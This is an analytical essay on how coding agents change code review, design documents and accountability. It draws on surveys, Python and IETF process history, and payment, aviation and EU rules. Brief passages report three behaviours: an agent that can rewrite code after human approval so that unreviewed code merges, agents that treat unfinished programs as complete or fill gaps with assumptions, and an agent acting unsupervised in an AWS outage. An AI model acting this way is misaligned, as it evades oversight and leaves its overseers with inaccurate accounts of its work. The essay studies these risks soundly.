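Each sign can have other causes, and Storey gives no unit for the debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines it in a way that is easier to test, as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. Before releasing a change, the shop could ask two programmers who hadn't worked on it to predict which other systems it would affect. It could then compare their answers with what happened. If they were right about 17 of 20 changes in January and only 9 of 20 similar changes in June, the team would have reason to worry. The shop could also count how many people can explain each part of the system without asking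 an agent.

For now, most figures on shared understanding come from people rating their own. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people think review is working poorly.

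The 26% figure is also less alarming than it seems, because the other 74% include people who were fairly confident. On another question, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Understanding the intent may be enough for a page layout, but not for the refund code, where a single wrong condition can send money to the wrong person.

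### If an agent can explain the code

An engineer might reply that nobody needs to remember code that an agent can explain in a minute and rewrite in ten. People forget code anyway, and a colleague who wrote the code two years ago may explain it worse than an agent that has just read it. Programmers already rely on compilers and libraries whose inner workings they have never studied.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim that AI explanations help. Twenty computer science students read short pieces of Java code, some with the help of Google's Gemini and some without, and then answered questions about them. The students did well either way, with no clear difference between the two. While using Gemini, they were 11% slower to respond to a buzzing motor on their arm or shoulder, a sign of greater mental effort, although they didn't feel they were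 working harder. This is only weak evidence against the engineer's reply, because the code was too easy to leave much room for improvement, and explanations may help more with much larger programs.

The reply is fairly convincing for outages. Suppose the shop's refunds start failing at two in the morning, and nobody on call knows the refund code. An agent can read the code, trace the failed payments and suggest a repair, perhaps faster than the original programmer could. But someone must still decide whether to stop all refunds until morning, and the agent may be unavailable if the outage has also hit its provider. It can also mistake a fault for a deliberate rule, since the code doesn't always do what the shop wanted. The shop should therefore have somebody who knows roughly how refunds are supposed to work, though that person doesn't need to remember every line of code.

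Being able to ask an agent for an explanation helps less when people have to make a decision. For example, a customer might ask a shop to delete their personal data while the shop still needs old addresses for its tax records. An agent can explain the rules and write code for any option, but the shop must decide what to keep and for how long. If an agent has already made that choice in a change nobody read, the managers may not know there was a decision to make, and won't think to ask for an explanation.

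Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning software PyTorch, thinks this kind of agreement should be the main purpose of review within a team. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), Yang gives the example of AI-written code full of checks for errors that the rest of the system already rules out. A reviewer who only wanted to remove the checks could send the comments straight to an agent. Yang comments because the colleague who submitted the code evidently didn't see the checks as a problem, and the two need to agree on how the system works. Once they do, the colleague can have the agent fix similar problems without involving Yang.

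The ease of rewriting code with AI supports this view. Yang is happy to discard a change and start again, and expects authors to have an agent redo the code until it is obviously correct before they ask anyone to read it. A reviewer would then spend less time on small faults and more on what the system should do.

Yang argues that people must maintain this shared vision because AI models have no memory and rediscover the system every time they run. The claim about memory was only partly true even in 2025 because, as one reader pointed out, programmers can give agents files of instructions and memories. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI turned its preferences into rules that agents enforce. But written rules don't settle a disagreement between two people who want different things, so the team still has to agree on what to write.

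### Training the next reviewers

The engineer's reply is weakest on training. Someone must judge whether an agent's explanation is right, and today's experienced reviewers learned to do this by writing, reading and repairing code. If newcomers leave all of that to agents, the team may have no one to replace its experts in ten years. The gap in debugging scores that Shen and Tamkin found is consistent with this concern, but a quiz after a 35-minute exercise can't show what will happen over a career.

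Managers may also fail to notice the problem. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, when both groups had an agent, students with little background knowledge submitted code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood it less. A manager who looked only at the finished code could not have told the two groups apart.

Newcomers can keep using agents and still learn. They could ask about concepts, as the seven participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial did, or explain a change to a colleague before merging it. Companies will need fewer human reviewers if AI reviewers become good enough. But a company that expects this should still train some people, because it can't quickly replace their experience if the prediction is wrong.

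### Learning without making changes wait

People can learn from code after it has merged. A team could merge its low-risk changes immediately and meet for an hour every Friday, with one person explaining code that somebody else, or an agent, wrote. Storey recommends such walkthroughs, along with code review and pair programming. Storey also suggests asking an agent to rebuild a feature differently, because comparing the versions may help people understand it. Writing a second version was rarely worth the effort when people had to do it by hand.

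In *Cognitive Tours* (2026), Storey presents a tool for such explanations. A programmer builds a guided route through the system that links users' needs to the decisions, code and tests behind them. AI can suggest stops and point out when the route may be out of date, but people choose what to include, because the effort of choosing is part of how they learn. Storey demonstrates the tool on the tool's own code and has not yet shown that teams who use it understand their systems better.

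A busy team might cancel the Friday meeting. It can't skip a required review as easily, although it can approve one without reading it carefully and learn nothing. Houck (2026, *What are code reviews even for?*) notes that the team behind Meta's automatic review system sees loss of knowledge transfer as a risk that companies should monitor as they automate more. A company that makes review optional could monitor this risk by recording who has recently read or explained each important part of the system.

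A change may still need to wait when the team disagrees about what the system should do. If the shop merges code that treats invoices as editable, other programmers and their agents may build on that assumption before the Friday meeting. Agents can rewrite the code later, but the shop may not be able to recover the original versions of invoices that have been edited.

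## RFCs and design documents: agreement before building

If the shop's teams agreed before coding that an invoice is permanent, they could avoid the trouble over edited invoices. Many companies use a design document, or RFC, to reach this kind of agreement. Tane expects design before coding to fade away, because an agent can build several versions of a feature before anyone comments on a document.

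An RFC can do four jobs:

- test whether a design is likely to work
- compare it with the alternatives
- get consent from the people it will affect
- record why the team chose it.

Quick prototypes can often show whether a design works and which alternative is better. Other teams still have to agree to the design, and someone who reads the code three years later still needs an explanation of the choice.

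### What a prototype can settle

The shop could store its customers' addresses in a separate table, as a list inside each customer's record, or as a copy attached to each order. In a design document, the programmer would have to guess how fast each option would run. An agent could build all three in an afternoon, and the team could load a million customer records into each and time them. The test might show that searching by postcode takes 30 times as long with the list, which a week of comments on the document might have missed.

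Google's engineers used prototypes in this way before coding agents existed. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google* describes informal documents that set out the alternatives and their trade-offs, typically in 10 to 20 pages for a larger project. It calls "I tried it out and it works" one of the best arguments for a design, and advises engineers to skip the document if there are no real trade-offs to discuss.

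The article partly supports Tane, because it describes the main benefit of design review as finding problems early, while changes are still easy to make. But Google also uses these documents to reach consensus, draw on senior engineers' experience, and make sure nobody forgets security or privacy. It also requires a separate privacy document for every project. A prototype that passes every speed test can still keep customers' old addresses for too long.

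*Design docs considered harmful* goes further than the Google article. It argues that a review usually takes one or two weeks, during which nobody learns anything by building, and that hardly anyone updates the document afterwards. It recommends spending two days on a rough prototype and then writing a short account of what the team learned. With an agent, the prototype might take only an afternoon.

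But the essay makes an exception for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the structure of a database or an interface that outside customers use. It also accepts detailed RFCs where strangers must write programs that work together. It relies on code review to catch a bad design, so a team that followed its advice and also dropped code review might give colleagues no chance to object.

### Rough consensus and running code

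The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, combined documents with working programs long before AI. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) traces the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", to a 1992 talk by Dave Clark. "Running code" means that the IETF values working programs more than theoretical designs.

"Rough consensus" means the group has properly considered and answered every technical objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy. The group's chair decides whether it has done so, and a large majority is not enough. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of asking whether everyone is OK with it, because people object to many things they could accept. The chair should then ask those who can't live with it for their reasons.

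*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, requires several independent parties to implement a specification and show that their versions work together before it can become a full Internet Standard. All interested parties must also have a chance to comment. A specification can usually enter the first stage without a working program, though having one helps its case.

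Three versions by the same agent would be a poor substitute for independent ones. If two programmers who have never met build from the same document and their programs can exchange messages, the document is probably clear. But two copies of an AI model may fill a gap in the document in the same way. Their programs would then work together, and nobody would notice the gap until someone else filled it differently.

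Easy coding also makes running code less persuasive. On the IETF's mailing list in 2013, one participant warned that people could write something barely usable and claim to be right because nobody else had any code. Anyone in a design dispute can now have an agent write such a program.

Documents have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham told an IETF meeting in Vienna that AI-generated drafts were flooding some groups, and that the effort of writing a draft had become a less useful sign that a participant was serious. If someone generates a draft in ten minutes and 30 people spend an hour each reading it, the readers together spend 180 times as long as the author did.

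### How Python got lazy imports

The programming language Python has its own kind of RFC, the Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP). *PEP 1* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000) makes each proposal's author responsible for building consensus and recording dissent. The author must also list rejected ideas with the reasons against them, partly so that people don't keep proposing them. An archived version from July 2000 advised authors to reach consensus before writing code. The current version still acknowledges that this has merit, but it recommends developing a prototype alongside the document because some good ideas turn out to be impractical.

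Python programs normally load all the modules, or files of reusable code, that they might need when they start. PEP 690 proposed "lazy imports", which load a module only when the program first uses it. The feature was already more than a prototype. *The return of lazy imports for Python* (Edge, 2022) reports that Meta had it in its own version of Python and had reduced the start-up time of some tools by up to 70%. The proposal also had published code that other developers could try.

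Python's elected Steering Council rejected PEP 690 in December 2022. The proposal would have let an application's developer turn on lazy loading for the whole program, including libraries that other people maintained. Some modules do important work as they load, such as adding themselves to a list of plug-ins, so library maintainers would have faced pressure to test their code both with and without lazy loading. The Council warned of a split in the community. Many members also disliked details of the code, but the Council would have rejected the proposal even if those had been fixed.

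In October 2025 a larger group, including one of PEP 690's authors, tried again. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that programmers write "lazy" before each import they want to delay. Existing programs would behave as before, and a library would normally use lazy imports only where its own developers had asked for them. The document lists 16 rejected ideas, including making lazy loading the default. The council accepted the proposal a month later, and Python (2026) lists lazy imports among the biggest changes in version 3.15, released on 9 October 2026.

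The new design succeeded partly because it needed cooperation from fewer people. Maintainers who didn't want lazy imports could mostly ignore them. Agents might have shortened the nearly three years between the proposals, but PEP 690 did not fail for lack of code. Its critics had to explain their objections, and somebody had to design a version they could accept.

Controlling all the code may not solve the problem either. Méndez Bravo reported that lazy imports had worked well at Instagram, but a participant in the online discussion of *PEP 810* wrote that companies trying the global approach "hit a wall" even when they controlled all their code.

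### An interface that five teams use

Suppose five other teams at the shop use the accounts team's address interface: warehouse, invoices, fraud checks, customer support and the phone app. The interface returns one address per customer. The accounts team wants it to return a list instead, and an agent can rewrite it in an hour. The hours below are invented, but they show which parts of the work take less time.

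| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Write the new interface | 24 | 1 |
| Edit the five teams' programs | 80 | 5 |
| Decide what each program should do with several addresses | 20 | 20 |
| Check the edited programs | 20 | 20 |
| Release everything in a safe order | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 154 | 56 |

Agents save almost two-thirds of the labour, and AI reviewers might reduce the checking as well. But writing code's share of the time has fallen from about two-thirds by hand to about a tenth with agents, so most of the remaining work is deciding, checking and coordinating.

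Suppose the accounts team skips the RFC and lets each team's agent adapt to the new interface. The warehouse's agent prints the first address on the list, the invoice team's agent uses the newest, and the fraud team's agent checks the one the customer marked as default. Each program passes its own tests, but the shop may run its fraud check on one address and send the parcel to another.

Even with only two reasonable ways to choose an address, five agents choosing at random would all agree one time in 16. Agents based on the same model would probably agree more often, but they might agree on a rule the warehouse can't use.

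The accounts team can still use the agents' speed to improve its RFC. It could attach a working copy of each team's program, so the warehouse team sees an actual label instead of imagining one from a five-page description. The warehouse team might then object within minutes. It might also say that it is replacing its whole system in March and doesn't want to touch the old one before then, which the accounts team's agent could not have learned from the code.

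Members of an approval board often know little about the changes they judge, but these five teams know how the new interface would affect their own work. The teams may not need to approve every detail, and a one-page document might be enough to settle which address each program should use.

The accounts team could also reduce how much agreement it needs, as PEP 810 did. It could leave the old interface in place, returning only the default address, and add a new one that each team would switch to when ready. Agents make it easier to maintain two versions, so this option is now more attractive. But if four teams switch within a week and the warehouse takes five months, the accounts team has to keep the old interface running for all five.

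### Writing the specification first or building first

Developers who work with agents disagree about whether to write a specification before building. Jain wants people to review specifications instead of code. Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, also favours precise specifications. In InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery*, Stern argues that coding was never the bottleneck and that communication is now the work itself. Stern thinks five people can agree on what they want but fifteen usually can't. Five people form 10 pairs who might misunderstand each other, and fifteen form 105.

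A reader replied to Jain's essay that a full specification is harder to write than the code, because ordinary words are ambiguous. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a team that writes "must" instead of "should" in its instructions, since an agent may treat "should" as optional. Agents also tend to fill gaps with their own assumptions instead of asking.

Lopopolo prefers to build first. He told Tessl it is easier to have an agent write the code, discuss and refine it as a team, and then extract a specification. His team did this with Symphony, its system for supervising agents. One agent wrote a specification from the existing code, and a second built a new version from the specification alone. A third compared the two versions and suggested corrections to the specification. The team repeated the cycle until agents could reliably reproduce the system from the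 specification.

This process is a good test of whether a document describes a program completely, but it can't show whether another team wants the program. Lopopolo's team had discussed the code before extracting the specification, but people outside the team might have raised different objections.

Teams can also combine design documents with prototypes. *Thoughts on the Agentic SDLC* (2026), a reply to Tane, suggests that a design document should state what the team still needs to learn, since only a prototype can answer some questions. The author would keep the traditional stages partly because they stop teams from skipping hard conversations. Building first seems reasonable for a feature that affects only one team. If five teams depend on the result, the programmer should probably write a page and talk to them before merging anything, but can build prototypes in the meantime.

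### Why OpenAI's team still writes design documents

Lopopolo's team made human code review optional, but it keeps design documents, plans and decision logs with the code. Lopopolo explains that anything Codex can't see while it works "effectively doesn't exist" for it. If the team settles a design question in a chat, someone has to put the answer where the agents will find it. Small changes get a brief, temporary plan, while complex work gets a longer one with a record of progress and decisions.

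Automatic checks look for outdated or badly linked documents. An agent also regularly searches for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. This partly answers the complaint that nobody updates design documents.

An agent can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Suppose a shop chose a single default address because its label printer could handle only one. The code contains the rule but may not include the reason for it. When the warehouse buys a better printer, neither a new programmer nor an agent will be able to tell from the code that the shop can drop the rule.

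A team can record its reasons without making anyone wait. After a meeting, one agent could write up the decision while another starts on the code, and someone who attended could correct the record later. Getting consent does require waiting, because the warehouse team needs a chance to object before the change affects its parcels.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence on RFCs is thinner than the evidence on code review. Researchers can count comments and later defects across thousands of pull requests, but much of the case for design documents comes from engineers describing how their own organisations work. Industrial Empathy explains why Google writes design documents but does not measure whether projects that had one turned out better.

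Research on writing specifications for agents is also very new. Many of the works cited by *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) appeared in the same year, and some are case studies of a single project. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, from August 2026, describes itself as the first systematic study of how developers use the method. It notes that a developer and an agent can now draft a specification in minutes, so the labour that once deterred most projects may no longer be a reason to skip it. AI has therefore made writing the document less work, as well as rewriting the code.

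In *SpecFirst* (2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch, some of them starting with a description of the program's behaviour that another agent had prepared. These agents wrote 7% to 29% more code and covered more of the required behaviour, while the others tended to stop early, treating unfinished programs as complete. The result supports giving agents a specification, but the experiment did not require a group of people to agree on what the program should do.

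A specification can also exist without anyone having thought much about it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found six in which agents had committed every specification. In another project, 13 of the 17 specifications were placeholders that nobody filled in. Across all the projects, only 39% of the added lines came from changes that pointed to an existing specification. Companies may be more careful than students, but a manager still can't assume that anyone has read a file labelled "specification".

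A company could check whether RFCs help by recording which interface changes its teams discussed in advance and which changes later broke another team's program or had to be redone. It would need to compare changes of similar size and risk, because teams are more likely to write an RFC for a change that already worries them.

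## Accountability for a change

Accountability for a change means that a named person or body has to answer for it and bear the consequences. Suppose the shop's five teams agree on the new address interface and a colleague approves the code, but 400 parcels go to the wrong houses. The customers will want their money back, and the managers will want to know how it happened.

Oversight has to work before a change takes effect, whereas accountability applies afterwards. A security specialist who blocks a dangerous change exercises oversight, even if nobody would have blamed them for letting it through. A managing director who refunds 400 customers over code they never saw is accountable for that code without having overseen it.

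People who expect to answer for a change also have a reason to check it first. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* claims that reviews improve when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. The claim is plausible, but the paper offers it as an idea for other researchers to test.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) uses a definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in which an accountable person must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. So answering for the parcels involves an explanation as well as a refund. A company can pay for a mistake in code that nobody has read, but it may find the mistake hard to explain.

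### What an approval records

Farrag and Saber compared the published documentation of four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) with the contracts that govern such tools. They conclude that an approval shows that someone with permission acted, but not what that person understood. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but has no field for what they checked. If the shop investigates the parcels a month later, it may find the reviewer's name but not whether the reviewer considered the warehouse. The log keeps these records for only 180 days, so after a year it would no longer contain the name either.

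The code that is released may not be the code that a person approved. A team on GitHub can set a pull request to merge automatically once it has its approvals and passes its tests. An agent with write access to the project can still change the code after approval without switching off the automatic merge. Two settings would prevent this, one of which cancels old approvals when the code changes. Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default. Easy rewriting makes the problem worse, because an agent could replace the whole feature between the approval and the merge.

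The company that makes Cursor also sells a product that rates the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the risk is below the customer's limit. Yet the company's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions. Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction, since people can delegate a check and remain responsible for it. But the customer is then responsible for a judgement that no person made about that change.

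Other companies also put responsibility on their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. According to Farrag and Saber, the paper found that providers give users rights in the code and make them responsible for its correctness. GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output, but Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the terms for large business customers that they searched.

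These findings concern documents, not what teams do. They are also easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that the documentation did not address some point, and further readings overturned five.

Better records would help explain a change. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links each saved change to the agent sessions behind it, including the instructions, model and tools. They work at JFrog, which sells software for managing releases, and they report no use of the design. Every record must name an accountable owner, but naming a reviewer is optional, and in their example the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The signature would show that nobody had altered the record, but it would not show that the contents were true or that anyone independent had read the code.

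### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The blame protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had made a stuck-open valve appear closed.

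A reviewer can end up in the same position. Suppose the shop gives one programmer 40 agent-written changes to approve in two hours, or three minutes for each. The programmer can't refuse the work, and a faulty change gets through. The programmer's name is on the approval, but the manager who set the pace had more control over the outcome.

Accountability depends on the tool's settings as much as on the reviewer's time. Farrag and Saber list 15 mechanisms that make work wait for a check, and according to the vendors' documentation, customers can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass 13 of them. An engineer may have no say in these choices. But a reviewer who had the time to read a change and the power to refuse it, and who approved it without reading, deserves some of the blame.

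### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a series of outages at Amazon's online shop. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. The Decoder says junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every such change.

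Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Another Fortune article (2026) relays the newspaper's report that an earlier version of a meeting document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon attributed the one AI-related incident to an engineer following bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

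In its statement, Amazon called this a user error, which puts most of the blame on the engineer at the end of the chain and fits Elish's pattern. But Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, and the public accounts don't show how much control the engineer had. Several people could share the responsibility, including whoever left the wiki out of date and whoever designed those systems.

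An outage in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, led to a similar dispute. An employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed badly configured permissions, which it said could cause the same trouble with any tool, and said the outage had affected one service in one region. AWS then began requiring peer review for access to running systems, though The Stack notes that it didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents' access.

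Limiting access can prevent damage, but a blanket sign-off rule like the one in the press reports might mostly name someone responsible for each change. A senior engineer with eight junior colleagues who each submitted five AI-assisted changes a day would have 40 to approve daily, which could leave little time to review each one.

### What laws and standards require

Rules require some companies to review changes, even if the companies think review is no longer worth the time. But the rules require a human reader less often than many programmers might expect.

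| Rule | Must a person review the code? | Could an AI reviewer do it? | Is saving rework a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | No | Yes, as an automated review | Yes, among others |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US company accounts) | No | Yes, if the company can show that its controls work | No |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Usually, for the most critical software | In principle, but it would be hard to qualify | No |
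| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | No | Yes | No |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | No | Yes, but the company still pays for harm | No |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires businesses that handle card data to review their custom software for security weaknesses before releasing it. A manual review takes at least three people, because the reviewer can't be the author and a manager who is neither of them must approve the result. These conditions don't apply to an automated review, but the business must still separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes are released.

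The standard gives several reasons. One, which resembles Fagan's case for inspections, is that vulnerable code is "far more difficult and expensive to address" after release. Others are that criminals exploit weaknesses to steal account data, and that separating roles forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice. Coding agents weaken only the part of the first reason that concerns labour.

In separate, non-compulsory guidance on AI, the PCI Security Standards Council says that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility" and so should not give management approvals. It also advises against automating the whole path from writing code to releasing it, and wants a single person to be responsible for what an AI system does. Under the guidance, AI can still inform a person's decision, and for work such as installing security patches, a person can approve a whole class of actions in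 advance if a risk analysis supports this.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and management to assess the controls behind them. The Act doesn't mention code review, but auditors examine how a company controls changes to programs such as billing software, because changing one line could misstate its revenue. Companies commonly have different people write and release a change, and record who approved it. An AI reviewer could be one of these controls, but a person would still have to certify the financial reports.

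DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how developers can satisfy regulators that aircraft software is safe. It sorts software into five levels by how serious the effects of a failure could be. At the highest level, where a failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence. Independence normally means that someone other than the developer does the checking, but the standard also allows a tool that achieves the same thing.

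If a tool replaces a human check and nobody verifies its output, the developer must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it does the job reliably. That would be difficult for a language model that may give different outputs for the same code. Easy rewriting also saves less effort in this field, because the developer has to work out what each change affects and verify those parts again.

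The EU's Cyber Resilience Act aims to protect users from insecure hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as routers and phone apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include testing and reviewing security regularly, which the Act doesn't require humans to do, and fixing weaknesses without delay, which coding agents should make easier. The manufacturer is responsible for a product's security, whoever wrote the code.

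The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or loss of personal data caused by a defect without proving that the company was careless. A record of review, whether by a human or an AI, would therefore not excuse the company. The company also can't use a contract to escape this liability. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property that people use only for work.

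The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act places coding agents in that class.

### Linux, LLVM and other open-source projects

An open-source project usually has no customers to compensate and can't dismiss a volunteer, so it relies on contributors to take responsibility for their work. The Linux kernel has required a "Signed-off-by" line on each patch since 2004, after a lawsuit raised doubts about where some of its code came from. Contributors add the line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can legally certify this. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. A separate line can name the AI tool.

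LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but requires them to read and review the output before asking anyone else to. Contributors count as the authors and must be able to answer questions about the work. The policy also bars agents from acting in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. These rules are mainly meant to protect maintainers' time from contributions that take more effort to review than they are worth to the project.

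The reasons for both policies hold even when code takes little work to rewrite. LLVM adopted its policy partly because a first draft now takes so little work that a stranger can produce a patch in minutes and leave the maintainers to find out whether it is any good.

Such rules are still uncommon, even among popular projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. A policy also can't show that a contributor has read the code, though a reviewer can find out a good deal by asking questions.

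### Answering for code without reading it

An engineer might agree that somebody must answer for a change but deny that this person needs to read it. The company or the person who gave the agent its task could take responsibility. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison, but nobody expects chief executives to read their accounting software. Product liability law also makes companies pay for defects that their managers knew nothing about.

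The proposal has an advantage for companies. If the shop has to pay for every misdirected parcel, it has a reason to find the best protection, whether that is a human reviewer, more tests or a slower release. A law requiring human review might force it to pay for three-minute approvals that catch almost no errors.

This works only if the company bears the losses. Suppose a security product has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs its customer $10 million, and the contract limits the seller's liability to $50,000. A human check costing $2,000 a year would halve the risk. It would prevent an average loss of $5,000 a year, more than the check costs, but it would save the seller only about $25, so a seller that considers only its own costs will drop it.

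StrongDM sold security software to other companies while its team had a rule against human code review. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if such a product failed because of an error no person had seen, and names the engineers, the AI provider and the seller as candidates. A customer would presumably start with the seller, because they have a contract. However, Stanford observes that software companies still use the sweeping disclaimers they wrote when people read the code. The new EU directive would do little for StrongDM's customers, because only individuals can claim under it.

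Stanford Law School suggests that a company confident enough to stop human review could offer a new kind of warranty tied to its test results. At the time of the analysis, no company had done so, and insurers had no category for such software. Customers would also struggle to judge the warranty, because no industry standard defines what score is good enough. The proposal would be much more convincing if the seller accepted liability for its customers' full losses and had the money or insurance to pay.

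The company would also owe its customers an explanation. Stanford is probably too pessimistic in worrying that nobody will know why the software failed or how to repair it, since agents can already trace many faults. StrongDM's people also chose the scenarios and could explain those choices. But if an agent made an important decision that nobody noticed, the company could explain what the code did but not give a reason for it.

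Holding only the person who set the task accountable is harder to defend. That person is often the only one who looks at the code, and the proposal would remove even that check. In the sample of public GitHub projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had no reader except the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

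Most of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not reject code just because AI wrote it. But 41.8% said that before reviewing it they looked for evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 32.2% wanted an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent said that reviewers judge the person who submits the code, not the AI model, so that person has to vouch for it.

Survey respondents also answered questions about code that had passed its tests and was described as tidier but unchanged in behavior. If a person had written the code, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation, compared with 19.7% if AI had written it. The gap may be exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

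These reviewers want someone who can explain the change. A contributor who hasn't read it can promise to take the blame, but the reviewer still has to work out what the code is for and whether it is safe. Rahman and colleagues call this work "reviewability debt". One respondent said a submission might save its author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. A company can pay its reviewers for that time, but an open-source maintainer may have to use their own free time.

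It is also unfair to blame a programmer who doesn't control the conditions. Jain objected that the person who instructs an agent already gets the blame when its change breaks something. Blaming that person would be more reasonable if they could choose the tests, delay the release and ask a colleague for help. If a manager turns off compulsory review to save time, the manager should answer for the faults that review would probably have caught.
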